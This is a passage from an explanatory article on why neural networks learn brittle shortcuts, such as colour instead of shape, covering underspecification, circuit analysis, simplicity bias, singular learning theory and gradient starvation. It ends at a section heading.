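# Why neural networks learn a brittle shortcut when a robust mechanism would solve the same task

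## What it means for two mechanisms to solve the same task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers supply examples with correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers, without anyone specifying the rule the network should follow. Usually more than one rule would produce those answers, and networks often learn one that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

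A trained network's mechanism is the internal computation by which it turns an image into a label. Suppose the training images show only red squares, labelled A, and blue triangles, labelled B. A network that goes by colour scores 100%, and so does one that goes by shape. On a red triangle, however, the colour rule gives A and the shape rule gives B. The rules also disagree on a blue square. Diagnostic inputs are inputs like these, on which two rules that agree throughout the training data give different answers.

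Nothing in the training examples favours either mechanism. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between the network's output and the label. At each of many thousands of steps, gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The sum doesn't include the red triangle, so two networks that give the same outputs on all $n$ training images have equal losses, even if their outputs for a red triangle differ.

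The usual safeguard is to test the network on images set aside before training. This can show that a network has merely memorised its examples, but not that it has learned the colour rule, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images (the two sets are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and that source contains only red squares and blue triangles.

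In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images arranged the same way, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the label, so it had learned location. It could also have solved the original task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

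Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. A robust mechanism keeps working when the input changes in ways that matter for the task. Which changes matter depends on the intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this varies with the observer. For example, if an object's shape and location both predict its label in the training data, shape is the shortcut for someone who wants a location detector.

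*Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to learn location rather than shape, or the reverse, since both are valid under the constraints of training. This is true of the data, but the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule can all make a network favor one solution over another that fits equally well. Such a tendency is called an inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

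### How much the data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period fits them as well as 0.4 per day with a five-day one. Yet D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

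Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracies on ordinary test photographs were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

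So the seed matters, although the ordinary test doesn't show it. But all fifty copies fell by more than fifty points, and the seed explains only the small differences between them. Some of the fall is probably due to lost detail that no mechanism could recover. The rest is common to all fifty, which suggests a bias in how networks learn more than bad luck in particular runs.

### When the shortcut helps and when it shouldn't be needed

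A network's use of a shortcut needs no special explanation when ignoring the shortcut would make it less accurate on the training data. Suppose shape gives the correct label for only 75% of the training images, because some of the drawings are blurred, while colour gives it for 90%. A network that ignored colour would have a higher loss than one that used it, and training lowers the loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show. If so, the ink carried extra information, and the most accurate predictor on those data had to use it.

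The puzzle arises when the robust feature is enough by itself. A robust feature is a property of the input whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across settings, such as the shape of a cow. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such a feature fully informative when

$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi^*(X)$$

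which means that once $\Phi^*(X)$, the robust part of the input $X$, is known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label $Y$. They argue that most datasets with human labels are like this, since people label the animal and ignore the meadow. When the animal is too blurred to recognise, people may fall back on the background, and then the background does add information.

Their two-dimensional example shows how much freedom remains even then. Let the robust feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ be 0 or 1 and always equal the label. Let the incidental feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ also be 0 or 1 and match the label most of the time. Now take every classifier that answers 1 when

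$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}})$$

All classifiers with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ make no errors in training, even on examples where the incidental feature points the wrong way, but only those with $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$ are safe against any change in that feature. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.5, an input with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0$ and $x_{\text{spu}} = 3$ scores 1.5 against a threshold of 0.75 and gets the wrong label. Data from more training environments, even an unlimited number, don't remove the ambiguity if all the environments follow the same pattern. Unlabelled data don't remove it either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that the inputs alone don't show that a bird's body is the robust feature and the water behind it is the incidental one.

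Many theoretical accounts of shortcuts assumed that the robust feature was only partly predictive, so they don't cover a task in which shape always determines the label. Others assumed that the shortcut was fully predictive and simpler to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) drops both assumptions. In its tasks, the robust feature predicts the label perfectly and a straight line separates the classes, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. Trained classifiers relied on the shortcut anyway, and the paper proves why linear ones do. Experimenters have also tested networks on images where colour and shape are equally valid cues. Cases like these most need explaining, because the network could have done without the shortcut and the loss on the training labels gives no obvious reason for using it.

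### What "degenerate" means

The word "degenerate" has largely unrelated meanings in this literature. In ordinary technical usage, a degenerate solution is a trivial or brittle one, such as a classifier that relies on the hospital's marker on an X-ray and ignores the lungs.

In the study of loss landscapes, "degenerate" describes weights that can change without changing the loss. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by $w_1 w_2$. If the best product is 1, every pair of weights on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ is equally good, so the landscape is flat along that curve. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a measure of this degeneracy, the local learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions in broader, flatter basins. They treat it as a measure of complexity, with low values for simple solutions. A mechanism can be degenerate in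 this sense and still be robust. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the flatter solution may sometimes be the brittle one, but that is a hypothesis about networks and doesn't follow from the definition.

Biologists use the word in yet another sense, for structurally different parts that do the same job. That sense matters when researchers examine the inside of a network and try to identify its mechanism.

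### How researchers identify a mechanism

Diagnostic inputs are the most direct method and need no access to the network's internals. Geirhos and colleagues describe images with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image classifiers label as elephants. Testers can also change one attribute at a time. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them did this about equally well. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences in similarity and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others. The method's weakness is that testers have to think of the rival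 rule first, so a tester who has only colour and shape in mind will not discover that a network counts pixels.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal values. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses those values to predict some property, such as the shape in the image. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change its internal values and see how its behaviour changes. Ablation removes a component, typically by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Activation patching is more selective, because it copies internal values from one run into another. With the colour-and-shape network, for example, researchers could store the values from a run on a red square,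 then run the network on a blue square with one component's values replaced by the stored ones. The two images differ only in colour, so if the answer switches from B to A, that component carries colour information and the output depends on it. Both techniques can mislead, because the choice of replacement values can change the result, and because other components sometimes compensate when an important one is removed, making it look unnecessary.

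With enough such interventions, researchers can isolate a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. In practice, a circuit is a small set of components and connections that preserves most of the network's performance on the task. Finding two different circuits does not by itself show that there are two different mechanisms.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

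Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested that step in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026). The task was to copy, so after a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They gave it to five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied only how common the copied words were in the models' training text. They extracted 75 circuits with an automated method that deletes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes.

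Much of the variety among the circuits seems to have come from the extraction method. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated extractions within the same band shared only 38.5%. Functional tests also suggested that the circuits were less specialised than they looked. Connections selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, when the researchers copied the internal state from a run on one band into a run on another, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found differing circuits that transferred broadly.

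A null result like this is informative only if the tests could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two separate routes to an answer, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each. In those networks, the same procedure did find a difference, as connections specific to one route did not help with the other. This control is artificial, and the main study covers a single family of fairly small models. The study also compares whole connections, so it could have missed specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

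The study compares circuits within one network, so claims that two separately trained networks "do it differently" need their own evidence. Later work has cast doubt on one well-known claim of this kind. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained to add numbers modulo $n$ (as on a clock face) learned one of two distinct circuits, depending on their architecture. Both circuits place each number on a circle. The "Clock" circuit adds the angles, and the "Pizza" circuit adds the two positions as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks of both types and found that the internal values formed the same flat disc in each, the shape that vector addition produces. In a network with a different input stage, the values formed a doughnut-shaped surface, so the method can detect differences.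 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that Pizza and Clock neurons differ in low-level details but implement the same abstract algorithm.

Separately trained networks can still have really different mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a test for this that doesn't require describing the mechanism. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the other network's internal values resemble those variants as closely as the original's do. They tried it on six hand-built solutions to one problem, four that sort a list and two that count its entries. Agreement averaged 0.43 among the different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a task of working out which person a sentence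 refers to, GPT-2 and Pythia models agreed closely within each family (0.73 and 0.92) and much less across families (0.13).

For shortcuts, disagreement on a diagnostic input is therefore much stronger evidence than a difference between two circuit diagrams. Two networks that label the red triangle differently are computing different functions, even if their circuits look similar. But the disagreement shows only which feature decides the output. A network that answers by colour may still encode shape in its internal values.

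## First view: training favours the simplest solution that fits

A network may label by colour, when shape would have worked just as well, because colour is the simpler rule. The argument is that far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complex one, so a procedure that stops when the weights fit the data is more likely to end with a simple rule. This doesn't require gradient descent itself to favour simplicity.

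Suppose a network has 100 weights, each of them 0 or 1. It follows the colour rule whenever ten particular weights have the right values, whatever the other ninety are. The shape rule works the same way but requires twenty particular weights to be right. About one setting in a thousand gives the colour rule, and about one in a million gives the shape rule. Drawing settings at random until one fits the training images would therefore produce the colour rule about a thousand times as often as the shape rule.

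### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this kind of counting on a real network. The parameter-function map of their title takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes:

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta$$

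Here $\Theta$ is the set of possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the network can express. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions correspond to many more settings than others.

Their network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ possible lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded the function each draw produced. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all had been equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats. The frequencies followed a regular curve, and extending it to all the functions suggests that the most and least likely ones differ in probability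 by about 39 orders of magnitude.

The frequent functions were simple ones. The standard definition of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A list of 128 zeros has a very short program ("print 0, 128 times"), while a list of 128 coin tosses usually has none much shorter than the list itself. No procedure can compute this quantity in general, so researchers use a stand-in, such as how far a standard file-compression method can shrink the list. Writing $\tilde K(f)$ for the stand-in, the probability $p(f)$ that random weights produce the function $f$ obeys

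$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $a > 0$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling on a function's probability, and ten extra bits lower it by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound only limits how common a function can be, so a simple function can still be rare. It also requires a map that is simple to describe and sends many inputs to the same output. As Valle Pérez and colleagues explain, the bound gives the form a bias will take if there is one, but the evidence that networks are biased comes from sampling. They found a similar pattern when they drew random weights for a convolutional network and looked at how it labelled 1,000 photographs.

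One objection to this argument is that complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, even if each complex function is individually rare. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that the two effects nearly cancel in a network with ordinary starting weights. Random draws from such a network give functions of low, middling and high complexity about equally often, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would almost always give a complex one.

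The same study also tested a weaker bias. In networks with a particular activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), drawing the weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more common. The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, which is good evidence that the bias affects what training finds as well as what random weights produce. With the ordinary weights, however, the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target, even though the target also fitted all 64 training examples. So a bias that usually helps a network generalise can also lead it to a simpler function than its designers wanted.

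### Equally valid cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this view with training images of simple figures on a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so any one of them was enough to determine which of three labels was correct. In the test images, the cues varied independently. For each cue, the researchers measured how often a network gave the label that cue indicated. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

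The researchers trained three different architectures, ten times each from different random starting weights. These were a plain fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while ResNet20 made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When they removed colour from the set of valid cues, the networks favoured size instead.

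On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. None of the three accounted for the networks' full accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether colour solutions also take up more of the weight space by comparing them with solutions that used other cues. Ordinary training hardly ever produces a network that relies on orientation, so they made one by training on all combinations of the cues with orientation as the label, and did the same for the other cues. They then shifted each network's weights in a random direction and retrained it on the ambiguous images for 50 passes through the data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while the others moved towards colour as the shifts grew. The size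 of the shift a network could undergo and still return to its original cue is a rough measure of that cue's basin of attraction, the region of weight space from which training leads to it.

The researchers also connected pairs of solutions by curves through weight space that kept the loss on the ambiguous images near zero. On the curve from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network classified images by colour for most of the way and switched to orientation only near the end.

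Finally, they estimated how complex each cue was by training narrower and wider versions of ResNet20 and finding the smallest that could learn the cue with under 1% error on the training set.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of use in ResNet20 | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

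The order in which networks use the cues matches the order of complexity exactly, and ranking the cues by basin gives the same order except that shape and size swap places. But the experiment covers only four cues, and its measurements are indirect. The basin test uses gradient descent, so it counts the starting points from which training reaches a cue rather than measuring the volume of weights that use it. A single curve through a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions also reveals little about volume. And a cue may need a large network because it is complex or because gradient descent has trouble finding it in a small one. The experiment strongly supports the claim that training favours cues a network can learn with few parameters, but it is weaker evidence that this happens because such solutions fill more of the space.

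What counts as simple also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on images made of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with the usual activation function relied mostly on the digit, but the researchers could shift the preference towards either tile by tuning the activation function. The training data and the general method stayed the same, so the preference for digits can't be a fixed property of gradient descent. This is consistent with the counting argument, since a different activation function gives a different parameter-function map, but it means we can't tell which cue is "simplest" from the images alone.

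### How much extra loss simplicity can outweigh

Counting settings that fit perfectly can't tell us what happens when the simple rule fits slightly worse. Bayesian statistics can, because it gives every setting of the weights some probability and lowers that probability as the loss rises. After $n$ training examples, the probability of ending up in a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to

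$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on the examples (here, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label) and $\varphi(w)$ is the probability of the weights before any data. The resulting distribution is the posterior. A region gets a large share of it by having a low loss, by containing many good settings, or both.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to calculate that share when the loss has flat directions, as it does in neural networks. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, set out, this volume shrinks roughly as

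$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

when $\epsilon$ goes to zero, leaving aside a slower logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

Two small examples show what $\lambda$ measures. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. A network that multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$ has the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. Its good weights form a strip along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the width of the strip shrinks only as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Both losses depend on two weights, but the second is less sensitive to their exact values. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, explains that $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in a model without flat directions and smaller in a model with them. A network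 with a million weights and $\lambda = 20$ has the same complexity penalty as a statistical model with 40 parameters and no flat directions.

The cost of a solution follows in two steps. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute little to the integral, so $Z_n(U)$ is roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, and that volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

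$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The solution with the lower total gets more of the posterior. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ is favoured, which *Patterning* (2026) calls the principle of internal model selection.

If the shortcut has $\lambda = 20$, the robust solution has $\lambda = 30$, and their losses are equal, the log-odds in favour of the shortcut are $10 \log n$. Every doubling of the data then multiplies the shortcut's odds by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Adding more red squares and blue triangles therefore makes the colour rule more likely.

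If the shortcut's average loss is higher by 0.01, the log-odds become $10 \log n - 0.01n$. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show that, in general, the two solutions are equally probable when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$, so the robust mechanism becomes more probable than the shortcut at about 9,100 examples.

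| Training examples | Log-odds for the shortcut, equal loss | Log-odds for the shortcut, loss 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.1 | 45.1 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 99.0 | −101.0 |

Even with the extra loss, the shortcut's advantage over the robust solution grows until there are 1,000 examples, then shrinks. If the difference in loss is 0.001, the point where the robust solution overtakes the shortcut rises to about 117,000 examples.

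A loss difference of 0.01 is small. In a two-label task where the robust rule is always right, a well-calibrated network would lose about that much by following a shortcut that fails once in 770 examples. At the crossing point, the training set would contain about a dozen such failures. On this account, a handful of counterexamples can make training favour the robust rule, which no number of ordinary examples can do. The exact figures are only illustrative, because the formula is an approximation for large $n$ that drops smaller terms, and the two values of $\lambda$ are invented.

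Researchers can estimate a network's $\lambda$ by randomly moving its weights around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise means the loss landscape is flat and $\lambda$ is low. Hoogland and colleagues did this throughout the training of two small transformers, the larger of which was a language model with about three million parameters. Periods when the estimate rose or fell mostly coincided with recognisable changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure. This suggests that $\lambda$ tracks something real about what a network has learned, but the experiments didn't compare a shortcut with a robust mechanism.

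### The same trade-off in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar trade-off by treating learning as data compression, and they test it on shortcuts. Imagine that two people have the same set of images, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever corrections the rule needs. A simple rule is cheap to describe but may need many corrections. For a rule $p$ and $N$ images, the expected total is

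$$L(p) + N \cdot h(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $h(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that remain to be sent. Plotted against $N$, each rule gives a straight line, and the shortest message comes from whichever line is lowest. The robust rule overtakes the shortcut at

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_{\text{robust}}) - L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{h(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - h(p_{\text{robust}})}$$

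Suppose the robust rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.81 bits per label, so the robust rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 images. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, that point comes after about 2,130 images. If the shortcut is always right, its total stays 1,000 bits shorter however many images there are, as in the equal-loss case above.

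The crossing sets a lower limit on the data needed for a robust solution, but Marty and colleagues point out that there can also be an upper limit. Sometimes the robust feature isn't perfectly predictive, and a more elaborate rule can do better in training by identifying which setting each image came from and using patterns specific to that setting. With enough data, the elaborate rule reduces the corrections by more than it adds in complexity, and the learner gives up the robust one. Here the robust mechanism is the simpler of the two, so the preference for simplicity favours it.

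One experiment used a version of Coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with added colour. The task was to say whether a digit was below five. In one group of images, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. Some images also had a strip of 32 black or white pixels down one edge, and a network that had memorised the strip patterns could use them to tell which group an image belonged to.

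In the first test, three quarters of the images came from one group, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always predicted it. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In the second test, the groups were the same size, which made colour useless by itself, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always predicted it, but using them meant learning 100 patterns. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead.

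Predicting *when* this should happen requires a value for $L(p)$. The researchers estimated it by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, at larger and larger sample sizes, and adding up the extra loss on new examples before performance levelled off. By this measure, a feature that a network learns from a few examples has a short description. To find the sample size at which networks trained on all the features together switched from one to another, they shuffled each feature across the test images and checked which shuffle hurt performance more. Across experiments that varied the features' reliability and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

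That is an impressive fit for a theory of this kind, although the real networks changed gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt switch. I would hesitate to use the result as proof of the first view alone, because "simple" here means a short description length, and the measure of description length also measures how fast a network learns a feature. The result therefore shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one a network uses when all of them are available. An explanation based on learning speed would predict the same result.

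The experiment also used small fully connected networks and features that separate neatly. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks, which have many partly predictive features, to be messier.

The linear classifiers studied by Nagarajan and colleagues are also hard to explain on this account, because a rule that ignored the shortcut would have been simpler and more accurate than the one they learned.

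### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

The counting argument and the free-energy formula both describe a learner that draws its weights at random, favouring those that fit, whereas gradient descent starts from one point and moves downhill. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer the flat, degenerate solutions that the Bayesian theory picks out. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to ordinary training is only a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* lists this connection as a central open question.

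Gradient descent matches Bayesian inference exactly in one case, when it receives random noise of the right strength at every step and runs for long enough. It then visits each setting of the weights in proportion to that setting's posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the chance of finding it in a particular basin then depends on the basin's depth and breadth together. Ordinary training is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. But that noise has a different structure, and training stops long before it could explore the whole landscape.

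Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training by SGD with Bayesian sampling. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using the same 10,000 training images and new starting weights each time. They stopped each run when the network made no training errors, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each list of 100 answers as one function, so about $10^{30}$ possible functions fitted the training data. For the Bayesian sampling, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation to the network that becomes exact at infinite width.

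The two methods found 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Bayesian samples. Accuracy alone explains some of this agreement, since both methods made errors on fewer than 2% of test images on average, and most possible lists of answers contain far more mistakes. But about 167,000 lists have three mistakes or fewer, and the two methods largely agreed on which of these were likely, with probabilities usually within a factor of ten of each other. The researchers found similar correlations with other architectures, datasets and versions of gradient descent, along with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map and not from SGD.

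Later experiments that sampled the weights of finite networks gave more mixed results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until they found some that fitted the training data. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues, using a sampling technique from physics, found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones or better. They used many more training examples than Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32.

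Pakman and colleagues therefore varied the number of examples. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which let them estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They did this with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours accuracy combinations it has visited less often. With 30 training digits, a typical network that fitted them all got 28.5% of test digits right, against 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent's lead generally shrank as the data grew. Across three architectures and two datasets, it was 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and 5 to 14 points with 600.

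The answer may also depend on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a full network. They proved that random guessing generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. So neither side is right in general, even for this simplified model.

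Volume seems to explain much of what training finds, but gradient descent adds its own bias, at least when data are scarce. These comparisons don't show whether that bias leads towards shortcuts or away from them, because their test images come from the same source as the training images. Settling this would require drawing random weights that fit an ambiguous training set like the one Scimeca and colleagues built, and checking whether the resulting networks rely on colour as often as trained ones do.

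## Second view: the feature learned first leaves nothing for the others to learn

On the second view, the order in which a network learns features matters most, and counting solutions ignores that order. Gradient descent changes the weights in response to errors, and a feature that the network learns quickly removes most of the errors. The network then almost stops learning slower features, an effect researchers call gradient starvation, even if those features predict the label just as well.

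### A worked example

In a simple version of the earlier example with red squares (label A) and blue triangles (label B), a very small network receives two numbers for each image. The colour number $x_c$ is +10 for red and −10 for blue, and the shape number $x_s$ is +1 for a square and −1 for a triangle. The output is $f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, where a positive value means A and a negative value means B. Both weights, $w_c$ and $w_s$, start at zero. Either number alone determines the right label, but the colour number is ten times larger in magnitude.

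Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss. With two labels, the loss on one image and the size of its gradient are

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, the distance by which the output lies on the correct side of zero. The gradient $g$ measures how hard the image still pushes on the weights. It is 0.5 when the output is zero and 0.0067 when the margin is 5.

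Each step changes a weight in proportion to $g$ times its input, so the colour weight grows ten times as fast as the shape weight. The network multiplies each weight by its input again to produce the output, so colour's contribution grows 100 times as fast as shape's. In the table, one unit of time is a series of small steps whose sizes add up to 1.

| Time | Margin | Gradient | From colour | From shape | From shape if colour were absent |
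|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 0.047 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.0067 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 152 | 9.6 | 0.00007 | 9.55 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

The 100-to-1 ratio comes from colour's larger input and stays constant. The last two columns show the starvation. By time 152, shape has contributed only 0.10 alongside colour, whereas it would have contributed 5.0 as the only input. Its gradient never reaches zero, so its contribution keeps growing, but extremely slowly. At time 1.5, the output for a red triangle is 4.95 − 0.05 = 4.90, and the network labels it A with 99% confidence.

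Adding a counterexample, such as a red triangle labelled B, changes this. Its gradient is 0.99, about 148 times that of an image the network already gets right, and the image pushes the colour weight down and the shape weight up. Starvation is therefore most severe when the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data.

### The same example without training

The first view, which counts solutions, also predicts the colour rule in this small example. Suppose we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve and keep only the draws that label the red square and the blue triangle correctly. About 94% of those also label the red triangle by its colour, so we can't use a preference for colour to decide between the two views.

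The views differ on whether the training path matters. In a typical random draw, colour contributes about ten times as much as shape, whereas gradient descent from zero always makes it contribute 100 times as much. More importantly, a random draw doesn't depend on what the network learned earlier. Suppose gradient descent had learned shape first and the network already had a margin of 5 from it. After another 1.5 units of training, colour would have contributed only 0.70 instead of 4.95, and the network would still label the red triangle by its shape. On the second view, two networks trained on the same data, with the same solutions available, can end up with different mechanisms because they learned the features in a different order.

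### From frequent features to strong ones

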